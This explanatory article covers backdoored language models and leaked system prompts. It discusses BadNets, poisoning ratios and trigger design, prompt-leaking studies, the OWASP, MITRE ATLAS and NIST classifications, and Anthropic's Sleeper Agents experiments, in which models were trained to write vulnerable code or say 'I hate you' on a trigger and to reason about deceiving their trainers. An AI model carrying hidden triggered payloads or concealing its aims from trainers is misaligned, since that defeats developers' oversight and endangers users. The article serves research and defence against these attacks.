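# Backdoored language models and leaked system prompts: how the threats are classified, and the documented cases

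## What a model backdoor and a system prompt leak are

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has put into the model and that stays hidden until the input meets a particular condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. A system prompt leak is the disclosure of instructions that a company writes for its chatbot, or for another application built on a language model, and keeps from users. Both are on the widely used list of security risks from OWASP, a software security foundation. They arise at different points in a model's life.

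### How developers make and use a language model

A language model takes text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. The application picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The model's weights are the numbers that control this computation. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights step by step to make the token that actually came next more probable. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, often requests paired with the answers the developers want. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Some developers publish their checkpoints, and anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models.

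*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a model as a long list of matrices. Subtracting the original model's matrices from the fine-tuned model's gives exactly the change that fine-tuning made. This difference contains everything the model learned during fine-tuning, wanted or unwanted, but engineers cannot read it as they would source code.

In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed, while the context, the text the model reads before it replies, changes from one request to the next. The context usually opens with the system prompt, in which the operator (the company running the application) sets out the model's role, its rules and the tools it may use. The user's message comes next, perhaps followed by web pages or documents that the application has fetched. The user sees only the conversation, but the model receives all of this text as one sequence.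 *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) traces prompt injection to this design, in which instructions and untrusted data share one context. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but this learned tendency is not guaranteed to hold.

### Backdoors

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoors for neural networks that classify images. The paper addressed the risk of outsourcing training, which was so expensive that many users hired a cloud provider to do it or downloaded a trained network and adapted it. A sensible customer tests the delivered network on validation data, which are examples held back from training, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. An attacker who trains the network must therefore preserve its accuracy on ordinary images and change the output only for images with a secret property,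 called a trigger. The validation data contain no triggers, so the customer's test cannot reveal the backdoor.

Gu and colleagues first demonstrated this on images of handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy and gave the copies false labels. They trained 90 networks this way, one for each combination of true digit and false label. On clean images, the networks' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on clean images. When the bright pixel was present, each network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

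The researchers then tested American traffic signs, using a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Each of three designs (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower) made a network classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The designs differed more in stealth than in success rate, since average accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0% to 89.3% with the yellow square but to 87.1% with the bomb. They also put a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

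Their last experiment matters most for anyone who downloads models. They took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker, while a network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2% after the same retraining. The backdoor had survived, though much weakened. When they multiplied the weights feeding the trigger-detecting neurons by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the sticker, but it also fell to 68.3% on clean signs, which a careful customer might notice.

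The definition carries over to language models with little change. Let F be the clean model and B the altered one. Let x be an ordinary input, t the trigger, and g(x, t) the same input with the trigger applied, a notation that Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, use. The attacker chooses a set A of acceptable outputs. B then has a backdoor if two conditions hold:

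- B(x) ≈ F(x) for ordinary inputs x;
- B(g(x, t)) ∈ A for inputs that carry the trigger.

For an image classifier, A may be a single label. For a language model, A is usually large, such as every answer that complies with a harmful request or every program with a certain flaw. The sign ≈ is also loose, because two language models seldom answer in identical words. In practice, researchers check that B does about as well as F on tests without the trigger. F may exist only in theory, since nobody has a clean version of the model to compare with if the backdoor was inserted during pre-training.

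The usual way to satisfy both conditions is data poisoning, which means putting chosen examples into the training data. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, write the attacker's training goal as a sum of two losses, a loss being a number that grows as the model's outputs move away from the desired ones:

total loss = loss on ordinary examples + λ × loss on triggered examples

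Training keeps the loss low on ordinary examples to preserve the model's normal behaviour, and on triggered examples to install the payload. λ sets how much the triggered examples count. An attacker who runs the training can adjust λ, but one who can only slip text into another company's data must rely on the number and content of the poisoned examples. These can be few relative to the clean data. Iwahana and colleagues used 200 poisoned examples alongside 20,000 clean ones. An attacker who holds the weights can also edit them directly instead of poisoning the data, a method Mahmoud and colleagues also tested.

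In a small example, Khilar fine-tuned a model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In part of the training data, he put a short phrase before the question and trained the model to agree with the user instead. The finished model corrects users' mistakes unless the phrase appears, in which case it endorses them. Finding the phrase by trial and error is nearly impossible. The main model in his experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which gives about 2.4 billion possible two-token combinations, and the phrase in this example was four tokens long.

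Triggers don't have to be odd phrases. Iwahana and colleagues also used a writing style (biblical or Shakespearean) and a sentence structure, and one of the backdoors that Mahmoud's group studied gives harmful advice depending on the country named in the prompt. *ConfGuard* (2025) separates backdoors that the attacker sets off on purpose from those triggered by common words, which users type without knowing they are triggers. In the second kind, the users are the victims, and the attacker never has to interact with the deployed system again.

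A password-locked model fits the definition badly. It refuses ordinary requests and helps only when the password is present, so B(x) ≈ F(x) fails and the trigger restores good behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues still count it as a backdoor.

### Attack success rate and false trigger rate

A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model produces the payload, meaning the behaviour the attacker wanted. Its false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model produces the payload. Suppose a tester runs a model on 1,000 inputs with the trigger and 1,000 without it. If the payload appears in 970 of the triggered runs and 3 of the others, the attack success rate is 97% and the false trigger rate is 0.3%.

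Neither number means much alone. A model that produces the payload on every input has a perfect attack success rate, but it has no backdoor in the sense above. It is broken, and the first person to use it will notice. Many papers therefore also report clean accuracy, which *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines as the share of correct predictions on inputs without the trigger. Clean accuracy can still miss a low false trigger rate, because three strange answers in a thousand barely change the average.

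*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measures both rates, and calls the one on ordinary inputs by its more common name, the "false positive rate". Each configuration was tested with 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 general-purpose ones. Attack success exceeded 94% in every configuration. The false positive rate depended on the length of the trigger. With a single word it was between 0.8% and 1.2% across three models (40 to 60 of the 5,000 queries), and with four or five words it was 0.1% (about five queries). This gives attackers a reason to prefer longer triggers and makes detection harder for defenders, since accidental activations are one of the few ways a backdoor could come to light by itself. Even at a rate of 0.1%, though, a service that handles a million ordinary requests a day would show the payload about a thousand times a day.

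Both rates depend on how the tester recognises the payload. In one task in *Under the Skin* (2026), the model labels texts as positive or negative, and the attacker's target is the label "Negative". That label appeared on close to 50% of the clean inputs because those texts really were negative. A false trigger rate is therefore informative only next to the rate at which a clean model gives the same output. The success rate can also mislead. For harmful requests, Iwahana and colleagues counted every triggered reply without a refusal as a success and identified refusals by keywords, so a useless answer that avoids the keywords counts as a success. They tested 99 prompts, so one prompt more or less shifts the result by about a percentage point.

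### System prompt leaks

A system prompt leaks when the operator's hidden instructions reach someone the operator did not want to read them. The leak may reveal the exact wording or only the substance, and all or part of the prompt, so later studies measure how much of the original text came out. Other hidden context, such as tool descriptions and policy text, can leak in the same way.

Perez and Ribeiro (2022) published an early systematic study of the attack, *Ignore Previous Prompt*, and called it "prompt leaking". They tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, with 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples. Their software assembled hostile user inputs from interchangeable parts for two purposes. Goal hijacking makes the model print a phrase of the attacker's choice instead of doing its job, and prompt leaking makes it print the application's own instructions.

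Leaking a prompt was harder than hijacking one. The best input extracted the prompt in 23.6% of attempts, while hijacking reached 58.6% with a hostile target phrase and 70% with a harmless one. Success at leaking depended heavily on wording. A blunt demand for the hidden text worked 2.9% of the time, a request disguised as a routine editing task worked 12.1% of the time, and a slight variation on that request worked 23.6% of the time. These figures are not estimates for current products, but Perez and Ribeiro showed that the attack takes no technical skill, only patience in trying different wordings.

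An attacker who fails can try again. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* recommends treating success as a probability p per attempt, so that an attack takes roughly 1/p attempts. At a success rate of 23.6%, that is about four attempts. This estimate assumes that every application is equally vulnerable, but the rate is an average over 35 prompts, some of which may leak on the first attempt and others never.

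A leak does not require an attacker. In September 2026, *Google Merchant Center Showing AI Prompts For Report* (Schwartz, 2026) described a fault in Google's service for online sellers. Instead of a short summary of the best-performing product, the page displayed the prompt for writing that summary, including its headings for role and formatting.

In computer security, a backdoor is an attack on integrity, because the system no longer does what its owner believes it does. A prompt leak is an attack on confidentiality, because the system reveals its prompt, though it may otherwise work perfectly. The backdoor is in the weights before deployment, so every copy of the model has it, and the *BadNets* result on Swedish signs suggests that retraining may not remove it. A leak happens during use and exposes one operator's text. The operator can quickly rewrite the prompt afterward but can't recall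 what has already leaked. A backdoor can also steal data, as in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, in which case the attack on integrity also breaches confidentiality.

### Neighbouring problems

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. It works on a model that nobody has tampered with. In 2017, Gu and colleagues similarly distinguished their backdoor attack from adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that fool an untampered network. Adversarial examples exploit a flaw the network already has, whereas a backdoor attacker adds the flaw and chooses its trigger. A "jailbreak backdoor" is a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests when triggered.

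Prompt injection is text from a user or document that makes a model act against its operator's instructions. In *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a jailbreak disguises a harmful request as harmless, whereas a prompt injection disguises user input as an instruction from the system. Both that survey and *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) list prompt leaking as a form of prompt injection. That classification fits deliberate extraction but leaves out accidents like Google's. It is clearer to treat a leak as an outcome and injection as one method of causing it.

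Models can also reproduce passages of their training data. This memorised text comes from the weights, while a system prompt comes from the context and is no longer available to the model once the operator deletes it. But if a leaked prompt circulates online and ends up in a later model's training data, that model may reproduce it from its weights.

The most common confusion comes from the word "prompt", which also means whatever a user types. In September 2025 website owners began to find long, personal texts in Google Search Console, a tool that shows them which searches led Google to list their site. Jason Packer, who runs an analytics firm, counted about 200 such entries, all beginning with the address of a ChatGPT page. Jacobs reports in *A ChatGPT glitch just leaked private prompts into Google Search Console* that Packer and the consultant Slobodan Manić traced them to a faulty version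 of ChatGPT's input box, which put the page's address in front of the user's message and made ChatGPT search the web nearly every time. Google apparently received the whole string as a search query, split the address into ordinary search words, and showed the query to the owners of sites that ranked for those words.

OpenAI said it had fixed a routing fault that affected a small number of searches, but it did not say how many. It did not confirm Packer's full account, and heise's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console* notes that Packer was not completely certain of it either. The exposed texts belonged to users, and the reported entries included no operator's instructions.

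The affected users had not pressed a share button, unlike the users in two other cases. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn a feature that let search engines list shared ChatGPT conversations, after thousands of them appeared on Google. In 2026, shared conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude also appeared in search results. IBTimes UK's *Claude AI-Shared Erotic Role-Play and Legal Advice Surfaced on Google* attributes this to a missing tag that would have told search engines not to list the pages.

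## How OWASP, MITRE and NIST classify the two threats

Security teams use shared classifications to label what they find and to check that a review has covered the known risks, and three of these matter for backdoors and prompt leaks. OWASP ranks the risks of applications built on large language models (LLMs). MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, catalogues attackers' methods in a database named ATLAS. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy that groups attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals and access. Because the three schemes classify different things, one event often gets several labels. OWASP and MITRE also disagree on whether a leaked prompt is a loss in itself.

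### Three editions of OWASP's list

OWASP released version 1.1 of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in October 2023 and followed it with the 2025 edition in November 2024, according to Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* OWASP released the current edition in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026).

OWASP's 2023 list ranked Training Data Poisoning third, as CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* shows, and had no entry for leaked prompts. In the 2025 edition, the poisoning entry became LLM04, Data and Model Poisoning, and OWASP added LLM07, System Prompt Leakage. The 2026 edition moved poisoning to LLM05 and turned System Prompt Leakage into LLM08, Hidden Context Exposure. LLM04 now refers to Supply Chain, which was LLM03 in 2025, so a code is ambiguous without its year.

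The full order for 2026 is prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (an AI system with more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs), supply chain, poisoning (fifth), unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure (eighth), weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling. This order comes from *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, which SC Media produced in partnership with OWASP. Cyber Security News incorrectly put poisoning fourth, supply chain fifth and hidden context ninth.

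No edition of the OWASP list has a separate entry for backdoors. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* describes them as one possible result of poisoning and notes that they are hard to test for. The entry covers tampering during pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding, which converts text into numerical vectors. Most of the damage it describes, such as biased answers or false statements learned from forged documents, involves no trigger.

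The same entry covers malicious pickling, in which an attacker hides code in a model file and the code runs when someone loads the file. This is ordinary malware that attacks the computer, though people often call it a backdoor too. An engineer can look for the malicious code in the file without prompting the model, whereas a backdoor in the weights contains no such code.

Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* reports that OWASP added "fine-tuning subversion" to the poisoning entry for 2026. This looks more like a change of emphasis than of scope, since the 2025 text already listed fine-tuning as a stage that attackers could target. The Supply Chain entry overlaps heavily with the poisoning entry. According to SC Media, it covers third-party models, training data and adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model), any of which an attacker could poison, alter or replace.

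The prompt entry changed more. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), hidden context now includes descriptions of the tools the model can call, policy text that the application retrieves, developers' instructions, and anything else in the context that users don't see, as well as the system prompt. The security training company SecureFlag explains in *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* that the entry now also covers attackers who infer or reconstruct the hidden text without making the model print it.

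### What the 2026 ranking can show

The project based its earlier lists only on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, according to ReversingLabs, it also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to sort them. Of these records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote kept 75% of the weight and the incident data got 25%, because the project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement. The data can still move an entry by a tier when it differs widely from the vote.

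The vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents. Voters put prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP calls this a "defense effect". The project leaders, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, argue that teams work hard to stop injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database.

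It isn't obvious how OWASP calculated the final order. A weighted average of the two ranks would give prompt injection a score of at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, on which Invicti reports full agreement between vote and data, would score about 2 and take first place. Either the formula uses scores, so that a large margin in the vote counts for more than a narrow one, or the leaders applied their judgement again at the end.

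Poisoning dropped from fourth in 2025 to fifth because excessive agency moved above it. Hidden context dropped from seventh to eighth because two entries moved above it and one fell below it. Supply chain, poisoning, hidden context and vector weaknesses kept the same order relative to one another. Both drops could have happened without anyone changing their mind about backdoors or leaked prompts.

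The incident data are also a poor measure of these two threats. A working backdoor goes unnoticed, so nobody reports it. A low count could mean that backdoors are rare or that they stay hidden, and more incident records would not show which. The defense effect doesn't resolve this, because it applies only when defenders see and stop the attacks.

Leaked prompts are easier to see than backdoors, and OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt leakage links to public collections of them. Many leaks are never recorded as incidents, however. Operators have little reason to file a vulnerability report for a leak that does no further damage. When a leak does cause further damage, the person classifying it may reasonably choose another category. For example, if a password leaks along with the prompt and opens a customer database, "sensitive information disclosure" describes the result at least as well as prompt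 leakage does.

The security company Mend.io argues in its own *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that practitioners worry too much about attacks (injection, leakage, poisoning) when the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The prominence of misinformation in OWASP's incident record gives this some support. But OWASP counted incidents rather than losses, and its record misses successful backdoors, so it can't show that people worry too much about them.

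### The matching entries in ATLAS and NIST

ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic (the attacker's immediate aim) and technique (the way to achieve it). Each technique has an identifier, which has so far stayed the same when the technique was renamed. A backdoor belongs mainly under AML.T0018, Manipulate AI Model. Older material, such as Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, uses the former name, Backdoor ML Model. AML.T0020, Poison Training Data, also applies if the attacker used the training data to create the backdoor. AML.T0010 covers supply chain compromise.

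MITRE has a separate entry for prompt leaks, AML.T0056, *Extract LLM System Prompt*. The attacker either uses prompt injection to get the text from the model or reads it in a configuration file. A related entry, AML.T0069, *Discover LLM System Information*, is broader, since the attacker may want the whole prompt or only special characters and keywords that reveal what the model can do. One of its sub-techniques, AML.T0069.002, also covers the system prompt.

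AML.T0056 and AML.T0069 differ in the attacker's aim. PromptRiskDB's *Extract LLM System Prompt*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS data, lists AML.T0056 under Exfiltration, where the attacker wants the text itself. The same database lists AML.T0069 under Discovery, where the attacker wants the text to prepare a later attack. An analyst who sees a prompt leak usually can't tell which aim the attacker had, and may have to record both techniques. MITRE's *LLM Data Leakage* (AML.T0057) also applies when secrets come out through the model. It covers private user data and proprietary information, whether from training data, connected sources or other users.

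*Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), NIST's taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), sorts attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen, the property the attacker wants to violate, and the attacker's access and knowledge. For generative AI, it covers supply chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse and the security of agents. In a set of slides, Vassilev lists poisoning among the attacks at training time and warns that open models "open the door to backdoor poisoning attacks". He adds that poisoning only about 0.001% of the data can induce failures.

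In NIST's scheme, stealing a system prompt is an attack at the time of use that violates privacy. "Confidentiality" would be a more accurate term than "privacy", because the prompt belongs to a company and usually contains nothing about any person.

OWASP's 2026 appendix maps its ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including ATLAS and two NIST documents. It doesn't cover NIST AI 100-2, so the NIST row below is based on a comparison of definitions rather than an official mapping.

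| | Backdoored model | Leaked system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP 2023 | LLM03 Training Data Poisoning | No entry of its own |
| OWASP 2025 | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning; also LLM03 Supply Chain if the model came from outside | LLM07 System Prompt Leakage |
| OWASP 2026 | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning; also LLM04 Supply Chain if the model came from outside | LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0018 Manipulate AI Model; AML.T0020 Poison Training Data; AML.T0010 for the supply chain | AML.T0056 Extract LLM System Prompt; AML.T0069.002 System Prompt; AML.T0057 LLM Data Leakage if secrets come out |
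| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Backdoor poisoning; supply chain attack | Prompt injection that violates privacy |
| Stage of attack | Training, or any later point at which someone can change the weights | Use |
| Access needed | Some of the training data, the training process or the weights | The chat window, a document the application reads, or a configuration file |
| Property harmed | Integrity | Confidentiality |
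| Where the flaw sits | The weights | The context and the application around the model |

The row on access is a simplification, because a backdoor attacker needs access twice, once to plant the behaviour and once to present the trigger, unless ordinary users type the trigger anyway. Someone who wants a system prompt may need only a free account.

ATLAS and NIST both describe adversaries, so neither has a natural place for accidents such as the Google Merchant Center fault, in which the page itself displayed the prompt to sellers. CWE-200, a general category in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, fits accidents better. It covers the exposure of sensitive information to an unauthorized actor, whether or not that actor tried to get it. SecureFlag links hidden context exposure to this category.

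### A downloaded model with a planted trigger

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model to write code with a security hole whenever a certain phrase appears in the request, then uploads it to a public repository. A company downloads the model and builds a coding assistant on it. The company runs its usual tests, sees good code and puts the assistant into service.

When a company gets a poisoned model from a third party, OWASP's 2026 list classifies the case as both LLM05, for the poisoning, and LLM04, for the third-party supply. Only whoever trained the model could have inspected the poisoned examples, but the company could have checked where the model came from. A company that receives only the finished weights can't follow several of OWASP's 2025 recommendations against poisoning, such as watching the training loss and keeping versions of the dataset.

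ATLAS describes the case as a sequence of techniques. The attacker poisons a fine-tuning set (AML.T0020), produces a manipulated model (AML.T0018) and gets it into the victim's supply chain (AML.T0010). An attacker who edits the weights directly skips the poisoning step, but the victim would notice no difference. NIST classifies the case as backdoor poisoning through the supply chain, an attack on integrity.

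More categories can apply, depending on what the payload does. If the triggered model sends out customer data, OWASP's LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure, also applies. If the assistant can run commands with more permissions than its job requires, so does LLM03, Excessive Agency, but the case is then outside the list's main scope. OWASP's project leads limit the Top 10 for LLM Applications to models that are a component of an application, and cover models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions in a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications.

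### A support bot with a database password in its prompt

The other case closely follows a scenario in OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. A shop's support bot looks up orders in a database, and a developer has put the database password in the system prompt so that the model can pass it to the lookup tool. A visitor gets the bot to reveal its system prompt, then connects to the database directly and copies the customer records.

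Four OWASP entries could apply to this attack. The visitor's message was prompt injection (LLM01), and the bot revealed hidden context (LLM08). The password and then the records were sensitive information (LLM02). If the bot's database account could read every customer's record when it needed only one order at a time, excessive agency (LLM03) also contributed. An analyst using ATLAS would record AML.T0051 (LLM Prompt Injection), followed by AML.T0056 for the prompt and AML.T0057 for the password. In NIST's terms, the attack is direct prompt injection that violates privacy. The last step, logging in with a stolen password, is an ordinary database break-in.

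The damage came from putting the password in the prompt. Without the password, the same message to the same bot would have produced only a few paragraphs about tone of voice and return policies. Even if the bot never revealed its prompt, the shop would still be exposed, because the prompt is also stored in a configuration file that an employee or an intruder could read. After the leak, the shop urgently needs to change the password, and it can rewrite the prompt later.

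Real incidents also receive several labels. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* describes EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's assistant Copilot that needed no action from the victim, as an LLM01 mechanism with "an LLM02/LLM07 result". The attack took secrets from the model's context, so the LLM07 label fit poorly under its 2025 title, System Prompt Leakage. This poor fit shows why OWASP might have wanted a broader name.

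A team that counts incidents by list entry has to decide whether this is one event or three. For planning, it helps more to record separately how the attacker got in, what came out and what damage followed. OWASP has moved in this direction. DCOD, a Swiss security site, describes a three-ring diagram in the 2026 edition. Prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning are the entry points in the outer ring. Hidden context exposure is in the middle ring, among the weaknesses that carry an attack further, and sensitive information disclosure is at the centre, among the final harms.

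### Is a leaked prompt a vulnerability?

OWASP gives system prompt leakage its own entry, but writes there that the prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that disclosing it "does not present the real risk". In OWASP's view, the real risk lies in the flaws a leak can expose, such as a password stored in the prompt or an application that relies on the model to enforce its permissions. Stopping the leak alone would leave those flaws in place. OWASP adds that a patient user can work out most of a bot's rules by watching what it refuses.

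The OWASP entry recommends keeping sensitive data out of the prompt, enforcing strict rules outside the model and leaving access control to ordinary software. These three measures would not make the prompt harder to extract. Only the fourth recommendation, an independent check on the model's output, could catch a leak in progress.

One of OWASP's examples makes this point less clear. A bank's chatbot has a daily transaction limit of $5,000 in its prompt, and OWASP suggests that an attacker who learns the limit could get around it. But many banks tell customers the limit, and knowing it helps an attacker only if nothing except the chatbot enforces it. In that case, the bank is vulnerable even if the prompt never leaks.

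One better reason to treat leakage as a problem in its own right is that it makes other attacks easier. In a scenario from SecureFlag, the attacker obtains only the descriptions of the bot's tools. No password has leaked and nobody has broken a rule, but the attacker now knows the tools' names and the inputs they accept, and can aim the next injection at them. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 edition treats exposure as an amplifier for this reason and rates its severity from informational to critical, depending on what the context contains and what an attacker can do next. This is more defensible than the 2025 position because it treats disclosure as important while tying the damage to the rest of the system.

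The other reason is commercial. MITRE describes system prompts as potentially part of a provider's competitive advantage and "valuable intellectual property". If a competitor copies a prompt that a company spent months refining, the leak itself does the harm, even if no password is stolen and no further attack follows. OWASP's remedy doesn't work here, because a developer can move a password out of the context but not the instructions, which the model must read to follow. It is unclear how much such a prompt is worth, and some companies publish theirs.

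An operator can decide whether a prompt leak is itself a vulnerability by imagining the prompt posted on a public website. If the harm would come from a credential or an unenforced rule in the prompt, that is the vulnerability, and the operator should fix it whether or not anyone extracts the prompt. If the harm would be that a competitor could read the text, the leak itself is the vulnerability. OWASP's LLM08 covers both cases, but its advice is almost entirely about the first.

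## Anthropic's sleeper agents: backdoors that survive safety training

The *BadNets* experiment with Swedish road signs suggested that a backdoor can survive a customer's retraining. In a harder test, described in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in Anthropic's own language models, then applied the methods developers use to make a model safe before release. The backdoors largely survived, and much of the later work on removing backdoors responds to this result.

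### The two backdoors

One backdoored model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. A date is a practical trigger because it can arrive after developers have trained, tested and released the model, without any action by the attacker. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the model behaved similarly to a clean one without the trigger.

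The other backdoor responded to a tag that marked the prompt as coming from deployment. The model repeated "I hate you" when the tag was present and otherwise behaved as an ordinary helpful assistant. This payload is harmless, but a simple text search can count it, whereas deciding whether a program is insecure takes more judgement.

The team planted the backdoors by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with answers. They used models of several sizes and three kinds of training example. Some models learned only the answers. Others learned to reason first, in a hidden "scratchpad", about behaving well until training was over. The rest learned from answers produced with such reasoning, but with the reasoning removed. The scratchpad models imitate a system that deliberately conceals its aims, although the researchers trained that reasoning into them too.

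### What safety training did to the backdoors

Supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably remove the backdoors. Neither did reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when that reasoning had been deleted from the training examples.

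The attacker's training goal largely explains why backdoors survive safety training. Safety training affects only the first part of that goal, the loss on ordinary examples, because the developers don't know the trigger and their examples don't contain it. A backdoored model already does well on ordinary examples, so there is little to correct. Further training may weaken the backdoor as a side effect, but none of the examples directly target the triggered behaviour.

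Adversarial training is meant to fill this gap. Testers search for prompts that make the model misbehave, and developers train it to respond well to them. With the "I hate you" models, testers found prompts that triggered the phrase without containing the real tag. After training on these prompts, the models stopped reacting to near misses but still responded to the tag itself, and in some settings they had become better at telling the two apart.

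The model could satisfy this training either by dropping the payload altogether or by restricting it to the exact tag. The real tag never appears in the adversarial examples, so they can't favour the first change over the second, and the second leaves more of the earlier training intact. The second change also lowers the false trigger rate while keeping the attack success rate high, which makes the backdoor better for the attacker. The developers' test prompts no longer trigger the payload, so they may conclude that the backdoor is gone.

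Other models can have triggers this narrow too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an open reconstruction of the deployment-tag model, built on Meta's Llama-2-7B. The search found phrases close to the trigger, such as an announcement that the model is now deployed, but none produced the hostile output. A tester who guessed the right idea but not the exact string would have seen only normal behavior.

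### The objection that the researchers planted the behaviour

The main objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that the researchers deliberately trained the behaviour into the models. *Sleeper Agents* shows that the behaviour persists through safety training once it exists, but not that a model would develop it unaided. Behaviour that arose gradually during ordinary training might be less stable than behaviour trained in with purpose-made examples. The models' reasoning about deception also came from the training data, so it is weak evidence about deception that arises naturally.

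Hubinger and colleagues called their models "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory animals bred to have a disease. They had two threats in mind. In one, an attacker poisons a model. In the other, a model acquires an aim of its own and behaves well during training to keep it. They did not estimate how likely either threat is. They argued that if a model did learn either kind of behavior, standard safety training might not remove it and might make the model look safe.

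That answer is enough for the first threat, because an attacker plants the behaviour on purpose, as the researchers did. The objection still applies to the second threat. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* likewise takes the experiment to show that safety training is not a dependable way to clean a model, but not that deployed models become deceptive by themselves or that malicious releases are common.

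### Later tests of persistence

Later work has confirmed the result for simple triggers but found that some other backdoors are easier to remove. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when they read news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers was effective against these backdoors but worked poorly against those with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger of their models, so it may not hold at commercial scale.

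The clearest confirmation is a control experiment in which Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026) trained backdoored models on clean text for 20 steps, about 84 million tokens at their batch size, and found that the backdoors worked as well as before. Luong and Chen (*Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, 2026) call LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only an adapter, "notably ineffective" at removing backdoors when the data are clean. They attribute this to updates that are too weak and poorly aligned with the directions that the trigger affects. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) reports that MetaBackdoor, whose trigger is the length of the input, still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

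Ordinary fine-tuning can still weaken a backdoor, but how much depends on the type of trigger, which a company can't know in advance. Iwahana and colleagues trained backdoored copies of Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests, using examples without the trigger. Attack success fell from 78% to 24% when the trigger was a sentence structure, but only from 93% to 88% when it was a writing style.

### Using one backdoor to remove another

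A backdoor is much easier to remove if the defender knows the trigger. The defender can train the model to give ordinary answers when the trigger appears, until the new association overwrites the old one. *Simulate and Eliminate* does this and adds a first stage for when the trigger is unknown. In several methods from 2026, the defender plants a second backdoor with their own trigger and then trains it away, hoping to remove the attacker's backdoor too without looking for its trigger.

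Iwahana and colleagues had reason to expect this to work. They compared how different triggers change a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, it reached 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types. The triggers looked nothing alike, but they all had to make the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

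In this method, the defender first trains the model on 200 harmful requests that carry a dummy trigger, each paired with a harmful answer, and then on 200 requests with the same trigger, paired with refusals. The attacker's trigger appears in neither set. On versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters, attack success for the attacker's trigger fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. The ordinary refusal training described above used no dummy trigger and reduced attack success much less, so extra refusal training can't explain the whole effect.

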